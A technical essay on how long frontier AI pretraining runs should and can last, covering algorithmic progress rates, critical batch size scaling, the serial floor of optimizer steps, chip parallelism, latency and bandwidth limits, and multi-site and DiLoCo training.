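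Now take a developer whose run has already started on a fixed cluster. Compute grows in proportion to time, so after *L* years the model has gained 0.168 × ln *L* points from training, apart from a constant. Meanwhile the frontier has advanced by 0.55 × *L*. The model compares best with its competitors when the difference between the two is greatest, which happens at

*L* = 0.168 ÷ 0.55 = 0.31 years, or 3.7 months.

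Extending a run from three months to 8.6 would add about 0.18 points but delay the release by five and a half months, and the frontier gains that much in just under four. Using the three Llama generations separately gives values from 0.12 to 0.20 instead of 0.168, and so run lengths from 2.6 to 4.4 months. The close match with actual runs may be partly luck, since the calculation ignores everything that happens after pretraining and assumes that developers care only about their position relative to the frontier. The calculation still suggests that competition can set a much lower limit on run length than the cost of chips does. The formula is still 1/*g*, but *g* is now the speed of the whole frontier, including the effect of competitors' growing clusters.

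A run can also be well short of the limit and still achieve most of the possible effective compute. With a fixed deadline, a run of length *L* achieves a share *gL* × e^(1 − *gL*) of the maximum. A run of half the best length therefore gets 82%. At Epoch AI's 2025 rates, a three-month run gets 67% of what an 8.6-month run ending on the same day would. The shorter run lets the developer choose its algorithms and chips much later.

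### Faster progress makes shorter runs

The 8.6-month figure depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, and researchers' estimates of this vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which puts the best run length between 12 months (at 2 times) and 5.7 months (at 6 times). Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms the part of the frontier's gains that more compute cannot explain, and their central estimate is 6 times a year. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The best run would last more than three years at the low end of that range and less than three months at the high end.

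Past progress may also be a poor guide to what a developer gains by waiting now. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Developers have already made both changes, so if nothing comparable follows, *g* will be smaller than its historical average and long runs will make more sense.

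*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post by a self-described non-expert, goes further, arguing that apart from the Transformer and well-chosen settings, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, the best run length would be 21 months. But the post also credits better training data with a large part of recent progress, and a run that starts later can use better data throughout, so the 30% rate understates the benefit of waiting. The best run length depends on the pace of all the improvements that a developer cannot add to a run already under way, and none of these estimates measures exactly that.

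*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a factor of about 2.5 a year, which would give 9.8 months. The agreement with Epoch AI is weak support, because the pooled figure mainly reflects the falling cost of running trained models, which can drop even if the cost of training a frontier model doesn't change.

The table applies the formula across this range and beyond it, with hardware improving by a factor of 1.35 a year throughout.

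| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Best run length |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 21 months |
| 2 times | 12 months |
| 3 times | 8.6 months |
| 6 times | 5.7 months |
| 10 times | 4.6 months |
| 50 times | 2.8 months |
| 4,096 times (doubling every month) | 1.4 months |

The lower rows are relevant if AI systems come to do much of the research themselves. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, a developer that kept to an 8.6-month run would lose to one that started four months later with better algorithms. If their efficiency doubled every month, a three-month run would be more than twice the best length. Runs should therefore get shorter as progress accelerates. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* builds this into its theoretical analysis, where training runs shorten gradually as a software intelligence explosion approaches.

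On the same chips, a 1.4-month run performs about a sixth of the computation of an 8.6-month run. When algorithms double in efficiency every month, research makes up for that loss in less than three months. Better hardware hardly affects the best run length at that pace, which would still be 1.4 months if the stock of chips were fixed and only software improved.

None of these lengths accounts for a serial floor. A run of 1.4 months would have to complete the 3.75 million sequential optimizer steps in the Llama 3 exercise at slightly more than one per second, which is close to the pace the exercise already assumes. If the best length were one week, the run would need about six steps per second, or far fewer steps.

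## How many optimizer steps a run needs in sequence

A common rule of thumb for spending compute efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses all of them for every token, that means 20 trillion tokens. Training takes 5 million optimizer steps with batches of 4 million tokens, or 1.25 million steps with batches of 16 million. At one step per second, the first run lasts at least 58 days and the second at least 14, however many chips the developer has.

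Larger batches reduce the minimum number of optimizer steps a run must take in sequence, but a developer that raises the batch size too far gets a worse model from the same number of tokens or needs more tokens to get an equally good one.

### Why each step waits for the last

Each step has to wait for the last because it uses the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each parameter changed. The gradient is accurate only for the current parameters, so the software has to recalculate it after every update.

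Chips could avoid the wait by working from slightly outdated parameters, but this doesn't get around the limit. Lamy-Poirier (2021), in *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism*, points out that it adds noise to the gradient and reduces the largest useful batch in proportion to the delay.

Each passage of text in a batch gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and the software averages these estimates. When the batch is small, the average is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes it much more accurate and lets the software change the parameters further in one step. Once the batch is very large, the average is almost exact, and doubling the batch again uses twice the computation for almost no benefit.

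### The gradient-noise model

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Let *G* be the true gradient, *H* the matrix that describes how the loss curves, Σ the covariance of the gradients from single examples, and *B* the batch size. If the software moves the parameters by *ε* times the estimated gradient, the expected change in the loss is approximately

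−*ε*|*G*|² + ½*ε*² × (*G*ᵀ*HG* + tr(*H*Σ)/*B*).

The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which is higher when the gradient is noisy. Choosing the best *ε* gives

loss gain per step = maximum gain ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ *B*),

where the maximum gain is what an exact gradient would achieve and the noise scale is tr(*H*Σ) ÷ *G*ᵀ*HG*. If the loss curves equally in all directions, the noise scale is just the variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

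A batch one-tenth the size of the noise scale achieves 9% of the maximum gain per step. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves 50%, and one ten times larger achieves 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size makes each step 5.5 times as useful, while the second makes it only 1.8 times as useful.

Adding up the steps of a whole run leads to a trade-off between the number of steps *S* and the number of examples *E* (here, tokens) needed to reach a given loss:

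(*S*/*S*min − 1) × (*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1.

*S*min is the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch, and *E*min the number of tokens needed with a very small one. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as *E*min ÷ *S*min. Because *E* = *B* × *S*, the trade-off can also be written as two separate formulas:

*S* = *S*min × (1 + *B*crit/*B*) and *E* = *E*min × (1 + *B*/*B*crit).

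If the trillion-parameter model needs at least 20 trillion tokens and its critical batch size is 16 million tokens, *S*min is 1.25 million steps.

| Batch size (tokens) | Tokens needed | Steps needed | Days at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 25 trillion | 6.25 million | 72 |
| 16 million (critical) | 40 trillion | 2.5 million | 29 |
| 64 million | 100 trillion | 1.56 million | 18 |
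| 256 million | 340 trillion | 1.33 million | 15 |

At the critical batch size, the run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. Going from the first row to the last takes about 64 times as many chips but shortens the run by less than a factor of five. No batch size shortens the run to less than 14 days. Dividing a fixed number of tokens by the batch size, as in the opening example, gives an accurate number of steps only for batches well below the critical size.

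In 2021, Lamy-Poirier used the critical batch size to estimate the shortest possible training time for a trillion-parameter model. The estimate was about two weeks on the hardware of the time, or one week with a better way of dividing the work among chips.

### Where the model fits and where it fails

McCandlish and colleagues tested the trade-off on eight tasks, training at many batch sizes and tuning the learning rate for each. The curve fitted the results well on most tasks. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small image model to at least 10 million observations for a system that played the video game Dota 2. The noise scale, which developers can measure during a single run with little extra compute, usually predicted the critical batch size to within a factor of ten.

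The noise scale has been much less accurate for recent language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that it underestimated the critical batch size of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, by several orders of magnitude. Its derivation assumes the simplest kind of optimizer, and the version that takes little compute to measure also assumes equal curvature in all directions. Neither assumption holds for language models, which developers usually train with the Adam optimizer or its variant AdamW.

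Real runs get worse when the batch is too small, although the trade-off implies that a batch of one example would use tokens most efficiently. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 610-million-parameter model on a fixed number of tokens at different batch sizes. The loss was 2.579 with batches of 63 sequences, 2.563 with 252, 2.592 with 1,008 and 2.891 with 8,064. They found that the trade-off fitted their data well except at very small batches.

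To remove the problem with small batches, Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, models the loss differently:

loss = *L*₀ + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*B*^β + *c*/*S*^γ,

where *N* is the number of parameters and the other letters are constants fitted to past runs. For a fixed number of tokens, a small batch makes the third term large and a large batch makes the fourth term large, so the best size is somewhere in between. The fit has a flaw, since on one of the two datasets *L*₀ comes out near zero, as if a big enough model could predict text perfectly. But it agrees with McCandlish and colleagues about the serial floor. An unlimited batch removes only the third term, so reaching a given loss still takes a minimum number of steps.

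### How the critical batch size grows

All the estimates have the critical batch size growing much more slowly than the number of tokens. If it grew as fast, larger runs would need no more steps than smaller ones.

One theoretical argument implies that the critical batch size grows very slowly with compute. Near the minimum of a smooth loss, the squared length of the gradient is roughly proportional to the reducible loss, the part that more training or a bigger model can remove. The noise in the gradient stays about the same, so the noise scale, and with it the critical batch size, should rise as the reducible loss falls. In a widely used fit that Schaipp quotes, the reducible loss falls roughly as the inverse cube root of the parameter and token counts. Parameters and tokens each typically grow with the square root of compute, so the critical batch size should grow as compute^(1/6). A millionfold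 increase in compute would then allow a batch only ten times larger.

In DeepSeek's experiments for its first language models, the best batch size grew much faster, as compute^0.33, or about 90-fold for the same increase in compute. The best batch size here is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens. It is smaller than the critical batch size, so the two exponents describe slightly different things.

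More recent experiments suggest that the critical batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens, rather than on compute. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss at different batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the one that needs 20% more tokens than an efficient small batch, a stricter standard than the doubling that McCandlish and colleagues allow. The critical batch size grew with an exponent of 0.47 when parameters and tokens increased together, and almost exactly as fast when only tokens increased. When only parameters increased, the exponent was 0.087, so a model ten times larger could use a batch only 22% larger.

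Bergsma and colleagues reached nearly the same result with a different method. They trained hundreds of models, with 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter, and fitted a curve of loss against tokens for each batch size. They used these curves to estimate how many tokens each batch size would need to reach the same loss. The critical batch size grew with the number of tokens to the power of 0.46 in the smaller runs and about 0.5 across all runs. The two teams used different data, model designs and training settings, so their agreement is good evidence that the critical batch size grows at a rate close to the square root of the number of tokens.

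Measurements by Merrill and colleagues fit the square-root rule less well. They took checkpoints from the OLMo runs, trained each for 2 billion more tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that raised the loss by no more than 0.01. This critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. If it stays at that level, the rule will overestimate it for very long runs. But the team notes that the estimates might have been larger if the loss had had more than 2 billion tokens to recover.

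The table shows what each result would mean for a run on 20 trillion tokens. The best batch size from *Power Lines* assumes sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the step count for Zhang and colleagues includes the steps spent on the 20% of extra tokens.

| Source | Kind of batch size | Exponent on tokens | Batch at 20 trillion tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Best | 0.69 | About 100 million | 0.2 million |
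| Schaipp | Best | 0.57 | 23 million | 0.9 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Best | 0.38 | 8 million | 2.6 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical (20% more tokens) | 0.47 | 30 million | 0.8 million |
| Merrill and colleagues | Critical (levels off) | – | 17 million | 1.2 million |

At one step per second, these runs would take between two days and a month. The range is wide because the fits come from much smaller runs. The longest run that Zhang and colleagues used to set a target loss processed about 25 billion tokens, so the table extrapolates their result 800-fold.

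Even at small scale, the fits may underestimate the critical batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, with 10.4 billion tokens, raising the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the loss by no more than 0.004. The fit by Zhang and colleagues puts the critical batch size at about 0.9 million for that many tokens. According to the fit that Schaipp quotes, wasting 20% of the tokens should raise the loss by roughly 0.03, so the true critical batch size was probably well above 2 million. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes more cautious training runs, whose batches were all at least 20% below the critical size from Zhang and colleagues' fit.

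The Llama 3 exercise described earlier used batches of only 4 million tokens for a run of 15 trillion tokens, while the fit by Zhang and colleagues would allow batches of about 26 million. If that extrapolation is even roughly right, a developer with enough chips could have trained the model in several times fewer steps.

Under the square-root rule, the serial floor rises with scale because the batch size and the number of steps both grow with the square root of the number of tokens. A thousandfold increase in compute, about the difference between GPT-3 and Grok 3, raises the number of tokens 32-fold and the number of steps 5.6-fold. The number of steps would increase tenfold under the compute^(1/6) rule and about threefold with DeepSeek's exponent.

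By the same rule, halving a run's compute by shrinking parameters and tokens by the same factor reduces the number of steps by only about 16%. A developer already training at the critical batch size therefore gets a much shorter run only if each step also becomes faster.

### Increasing the batch size during a run

The critical batch size is small at the start of training, so a batch size that suits most of the run is too large at first. Batch-size warmup avoids this by starting with a small batch and enlarging it during training. Some developers of large models have changed the batch size during training, but according to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), they have not disclosed the principles behind their schedules.

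Merrill and colleagues tested batch size warmup by training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on 608 billion tokens. They started with batches of about 4 million tokens and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. Each time, they also multiplied the learning rate by √2. They compared this with two runs with fixed batch sizes, and finished all three runs with 50 billion tokens of training at a falling learning rate.

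| Batch size | Steps saved | Loss after pretraining | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million throughout | – | 2.606 | 2.549 |
| Warmup from 4 to 17 million | 43% | 2.589 | 2.543 |
| 17 million throughout | 75% | 2.596 | 2.551 |

Warmup gave the lowest loss and needed 43% fewer steps than the small batch. Merrill and colleagues conclude that warmup is the reliable way to train with large batches. The fixed large batch also looks good in their results, since it needed 75% fewer steps than the small batch and ended with a loss only 0.002 higher. Loss differences this small could be due to chance, because the team ran each schedule once. The small batch did best on the answers to a set of standard test questions, and the fixed large batch did worst.

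Warmup could probably save more than 43% of the steps in a longer run, because this run reached the largest batch size only near the end. Over 4 trillion tokens, the length of the original OLMo 1B run, the same schedule would save about 70% of the steps.

### Better optimizers

The optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into an update, also affects how large a batch can be. Momentum, which adds part of the previous updates to each new one, is a well-established example. Zhang and colleagues found that momentum made little difference with batches of 64 sequences but helped more with each doubling of the batch.

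A second approach is preconditioning, which rescales the gradient so that training progresses in directions where the loss slopes gently as well as steep ones. Adam does this approximately, one parameter at a time. Second-order methods use estimates of the curvature, and Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical analysis in which preconditioning raises the critical batch size, and McCandlish and colleagues suggested in 2018 that second-order methods might do the same. So there is good reason to expect Muon and similar optimizers to allow larger batches. The fits by Zhang, Bergsma and Schaipp can't show how much larger, because they all used Adam or AdamW.

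Better settings for an existing optimizer also help. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, usually stays at a standard value, but Bergsma and colleagues found that it should rise in proportion to the batch size. In their 610-million-parameter model, this lowered the loss at the largest batch size from 2.923 to 2.891, though that reversed less than a tenth of the increase in loss caused by the large batch.

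An optimizer that helps the model learn more from each token also reduces the number of steps, even at the same batch size. But training on fewer tokens may lower the critical batch size. If the square-root rule still applied, an optimizer that needed a quarter of the tokens would halve the critical batch size, so the number of steps would only halve.

### Training a smaller model for longer

Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. This practice, called overtraining, adds steps. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would need 1.4 trillion tokens, or 350,000 steps with batches of 4 million tokens. The Llama 3 exercise has 3.75 million steps, almost 11 times as many. A developer that enlarged the batch in line with the square-root rule could limit the increase in steps to a factor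 of 3.3.

Whether overtraining makes a run slower depends on what limits its speed. Bergsma and colleagues first assumed that the time per step is proportional to model size, as it is when only the batch is split across chips. Under that assumption, overtrained models were among the fastest to reach a given loss, because their steps are quicker and their batches can be larger. In one comparison with large batches, a model with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter took less time and compute than one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

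They then assumed that a large model takes no longer per step than a small one, as if chips could do all the work on a token at once. In that case only the number of steps affects training time, and the fastest choice was a large model trained on relatively few tokens, though this used more compute. Real training falls between the two assumptions, because chips can share the work within a layer but have to process the layers in order. The more chips a developer has, the closer its training gets to the second case, where overtraining lengthens the run.

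## How fast each step can go on a large cluster

One optimizer step per second is a convenient round figure, but steps can physically run much faster. Their speed depends on how many chips can share the work and how long the chips wait for their own memory and for each other.

### Four ways to divide a step

Most of the work in a step is multiplying large matrices. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) describe four ways to divide this work among chips and argue that there are no others. Developers usually combine several of the four.

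| Method | What it splits | What chips must exchange | Why chips wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients, once per step | The slowest copy of the model delays the update |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices in each layer | Partial results, at every layer | The next calculation needs the complete result |
| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | The output of each group of layers | Later layers have no work until earlier ones finish |
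| Expert parallelism | The experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Intermediate values for each token | Some experts receive more tokens than others |

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. Each group receives about two numbers per parameter at every step, or about 4 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per number. Chips can send much of this data while still calculating the rest of the gradient. The batch size limits the number of groups, since each one needs tokens to process.

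Tensor parallelism splits matrices across chips, so the chips have to combine their results at every layer before continuing. This takes so much communication that developers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where very fast links connect around eight chips.

Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication. Each group of chips handles a few layers, called a stage, and passes its output to the next. If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment. The software therefore cuts the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. With *p* stages and *m* microbatches,

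idle share = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *m*).

With eight pipeline stages, chips are idle 47% of the time if the batch is split into eight microbatches and 10% if it is split into 64. But smaller microbatches make each calculation smaller, so chips spend more of their time fetching parameters from memory. A newer schedule postpones part of the gradient calculation to moments when a chip would otherwise be idle. With *p* stages and at least 2*p* − 1 microbatches, it can remove the idle time completely, though it needs more memory.

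Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose layers contain several alternative sets of parameters, called experts. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips and sends each token's intermediate values to the chips holding the experts that will process it.

Falcon-180B's developers, for example, combined these methods to train the model on 4,096 chips. They split each matrix among eight chips and used data and pipeline parallelism to divide the work a further 512 ways.

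### Bandwidth and latency

Dividing the work into smaller pieces eventually leaves chips waiting. One cause is limited bandwidth, the amount of data that can be moved per second within a chip or between chips. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 300 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. To avoid waiting for data, it has to use each number many times, which requires matrices of roughly 900 by 900 or larger when the numbers are 8-bit. The links between chips are even slower, so the pieces of work have to be larger still to keep chips from waiting for data from each other.

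The other cause is latency, the minimum time an operation or message takes, however small it is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, even with very small matrices. Messages between chips also take microseconds.

When bandwidth limits a training step, adding chips still makes the step faster because a larger cluster also has more links. Each chip does less useful work, however. Utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips make a step four to five times as fast. Once latency is the limit, more chips don't make the step any faster.

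### The largest run in three months

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among a given number of chips. They used it to find the largest run that could finish in three months. Utilization starts to fall substantially beyond about 10²⁸ FLOP, and latency prevents runs of more than about 10³¹ FLOP from finishing in that time on any number of chips.

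A set of simple formulas in the paper gives similar results. They assume:

- batches of 4 million tokens
- a model with 100 layers that uses all its parameters for every token
- 20 training tokens per parameter
- at least 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it
- chips that never fail or slow down.

The simulator lets batch size and depth grow with the model. They grow at nearly the same rate, and the limits depend only on their ratio, so holding both fixed in the formulas makes little difference to the limits. In the simulator, H100s reach the bandwidth limit at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

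These figures are rough. Both limits grow with the square of the batch size and shrink with the square of the number of layers, so a threefold error in either input changes the limits about tenfold. The latency estimates are also uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude, according to the paper.

### The shortest run for a given model

The same formulas can give the minimum duration of a training run. In the paper's simplified model, each layer has two matrix multiplications, and the chips have to go through both once on the way forward and once on the way back. A step therefore takes at least 4 × layers × latency, which is 3.6 milliseconds for 100 layers at 9 microseconds. Multiplying by the number of steps gives

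*t* = 80 × parameters × layers × latency ÷ batch size.

The 80 comes from the four operations per layer and the 20 tokens per parameter. For a trillion-parameter model,

*t* = 80 × 10¹² × 100 × (9 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ (4 × 10⁶) = 18,000 seconds, or 5 hours.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph solve the equation for the largest model, so they do not give this figure. No developer could come close to achieving it. Even at 40% utilization, finishing in five hours would take about 17 million chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and utilization would be much lower at this limit. Real models also have some sequential operations that the simplified model leaves out.

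The shortest run at good utilization is a more practical measure. With batch size and depth fixed, the paper's bandwidth limit grows with the square of the training time, so the shortest efficient run grows with the square root of compute. A trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens require 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scaling down from three months at 10²⁸ FLOP gives

90 days × √(1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁸) ≈ 10 days.

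Starting from the simulator's 2 × 10²⁸ instead gives seven days. The ten-day run would need about 350,000 chips at 40% utilization and take 0.17 seconds per step. Neither calculation is in the paper. The table extends both to larger runs.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Minimum from latency | Shortest run at good utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 5 hours | 10 days |
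| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 14 hours | 28 days |
| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion | 1.9 days | 90 days |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 41 trillion | 8.5 days | 13 months |
| 2 × 10³¹ | 410 trillion | 85 days | 11 years |

Only the latency column gives a minimum time set by operations that must run one after another. A developer can beat the times in the last column by using more chips, but each additional chip saves less time.

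The table may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes batches of 4 million tokens throughout. Under these formulas, the shortest efficient step takes the same time at any batch size, because a larger batch can be spread over more chips. If the critical batch size allows batches of 16 million tokens, the trillion-parameter run needs a quarter of the steps. With 1.4 million chips, it could then finish in two and a half days at good utilization.

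### Why today's runs take months

Each training step of Llama 3.1 405B took about six seconds. That is some 1,700 times the latency floor of 3.6 milliseconds, and 35 times the 0.17 seconds per step of an efficient run at the bandwidth limit. So Meta's run was long because its 16,384 chips needed that much time to do the computation. More chips would have shortened it considerably before the network became a serious obstacle.

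Grok 3 was closer to the limit but still well short of it. A run of its size, 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, could finish in about 17 days at good utilization if the model used all its parameters for every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. xAI took 90 days, so it could have trained the same model about five times as fast with five times as many chips.

In both cases, pretraining took months because of the supply of chips and the developer's choice of model size. The minimum time needed to run the training steps one after another was hours, or perhaps a day or two on pessimistic assumptions about batch size and depth.

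The network will matter more as runs grow. If training compute grows 4.8-fold a year from Grok 3's level, it will reach 10²⁸ FLOP around the spring of 2027. At that size, a three-month run on H100s would be at the bandwidth limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projects that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be feasible by the end of the decade. With H100s and small batches, such a run would take nine months to a year or more at good utilization, which is about as long as developers would want to train. Better hardware and larger batches could postpone the problem. The latency floor, even for a run of this size, would be only about nine days.

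Hardware failures might become a problem sooner than the network does. At Meta's failure rate per chip, and with ten minutes for each recovery, the ten-day run on 350,000 chips would take more than twenty days. The simulator doesn't model failures, so its estimates are realistic only if developers can recover much faster or keep most of the cluster working while a small part is down.

### An earlier estimate of two weeks

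Lamy-Poirier's 2021 estimate of about two weeks for a trillion-parameter model is close to the ten days above mostly by coincidence. It involves far fewer but much slower steps.

The estimate was for a model with 1.26 trillion parameters, trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 6 million tokens. With the methods of the time, the fastest arrangement used 35,840 A100s and took 13 days, or 11 seconds per step. His own methods reduced idle time in the pipeline and spread communication more evenly, which shortened the run to 6.8 days on 38,640 chips, or 6 seconds per step.

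Those steps are slow because Lamy-Poirier limited how many chips could share the work of each one. Tensor parallelism was limited to 16 chips, the most that Nvidia's fast links could then connect. Pipeline parallelism could use at most 160 stages, one per layer of the model, and the critical batch size limited the combined use of data and pipeline parallelism. The latency of individual operations did not affect the result.

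The whole run is nevertheless short because the model trained on only half a token per parameter. Developers now consider about 20 efficient, and training on that many with the same batch size would take about nine months even with his improved methods. The original estimate is therefore a poor guide to the minimum duration of a modern run.

The links between chips strongly affect how large a model can be trained in a month. When Lamy-Poirier assumed that fast links could connect any number of chips, the estimated maximum rose from 4.5 trillion parameters to 40 trillion.

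### What would make steps faster

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ran their simulator with several kinds of improved hardware. The last column of the table uses the square-root rule to convert their results into the shortest efficient run for a trillion-parameter model.

| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) | Shortest efficient run for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers with ordinary links between them | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 days |
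| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 10²⁹ | 3 days |
| The fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 days |
| The fastest links and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ | 3 hours |

Faster links and lower latency help much more together than separately, because once one source of delay is removed, the other soon becomes the limit. Faster links are the more realistic improvement, since Nvidia already sold systems in 2024 that extended its fast links beyond a single server. A tenfold cut in latency would be much harder, because communication between chips would then take only several times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory. The paper treats that as close to the best that anything like current technology could do.

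Wider and shallower models would also help. Minimum training time is proportional to the number of layers, so a model with half as many layers and the same number of parameters could train in half the time. Developers usually add layers as models grow, though. A rule that the paper fits to an earlier set of models gives about 150 layers for a trillion parameters, 50% more than the formulas assume. That would raise the latency floor from five hours to nearly eight. It isn't clear how much performance a model loses by being shallow, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on the question.

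Sparsity, the use of only some experts for each token, reduces the computation per token, but it also makes matrix multiplications smaller and less efficient because each expert processes only part of the batch. If the number of training tokens still grows with the total number of parameters, sparsity allows larger efficient runs only when the batch size grows faster than the square root of the number of experts. In the simulator, the batch size is assumed to grow at exactly that rate, and the limit for H100s is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for sparse models and 2 × 10²⁸ for dense ones.

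Batch size affects the limit more than any of these. In the baseline, the critical batch size grows as compute^(1/6). If it instead grows as fast as DeepSeek found the best batch size to grow, the limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to 3 × 10³³. Economic constraints would stop runs from growing long before they reached that size. The paper describes this case as rather optimistic, but more recent measurements of critical batch size also point to faster growth than in the baseline.

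### Training across several sites

If chips rather than latency limit the speed of training, a developer may want a cluster too large to power at a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect the sites. Together, the sites would have about 3.7 million chips and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

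The sites would use data parallelism and exchange gradients at every step. The model would train on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, or 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange, so the run would last at most 5% longer than it would on a single site.

Signals take only about 24 milliseconds to travel the distance. Most of the quarter-second would be spent sending the gradients for 72 trillion parameters over links that carry 6 petabits per second. That capacity is 30 times that of the transatlantic cable MAREA, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

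The run is larger than the simulator's limit for an efficient three-month run on H100s, yet its steps last several seconds because its batch is so large, about 18 times the largest that DeepSeek used for V3. The batch size comes from extrapolating the square-root rule of Bergsma and colleagues. If batches of this size wasted many tokens, the developer would have to use smaller ones and fit more steps into the same 100 days, and the exchanges between sites would take up a larger share of each step. Epoch AI also assumes that developers can coordinate the chips within each site.

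Spreading a run across several sites makes more chips available but raises the minimum time the run can take. If every step has to wait 25 milliseconds for signals to travel between sites, the five million steps in the trillion-parameter example take at least a day and a half, compared with five hours at a single site. The added time would matter little to a developer whose run would otherwise take months.

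Companies have begun to train this way. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites GPT-4.5 as a model that one company trained across many sites. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer a single large campus where they can get enough power, because a network of sites is harder to build and run. It expects them to use several sites mainly for clusters of more than 10 gigawatts.

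### Communicating less often

DiLoCo, a training method from Google DeepMind, lets sites exchange data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their parameters. A separate optimizer treats this average as a gradient and updates the shared model, from which every site continues. Communicating every 100 steps instead of after every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 100. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, also reduces peak traffic by sending different parts of the model at different times, and training continues during the transfers.

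*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that, despite the risk that the copies would drift apart and produce a worse model, DiLoCo achieved a lower loss than ordinary data parallelism in models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, with less than a hundredth of the communication. The larger of these models was still about a hundred times smaller than the trillion-parameter example. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most comparisons had measured prediction error, and few had measured how well the models did on tasks after fine-tuning.

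DiLoCo makes scattered chips more useful by removing most of the delay caused by distance, but each site still has to take its own steps one after another, so the serial floor remains. If training can tolerate slow enough communication, a developer could even train over the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that this is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that such projects are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade.

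The newest version of DiLoCo, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), is mainly a way to deal with failures. It divides a cluster into groups that don't wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more tokens. When a chip fails, only its group has to stop, and that group catches up with the shared model when it returns.

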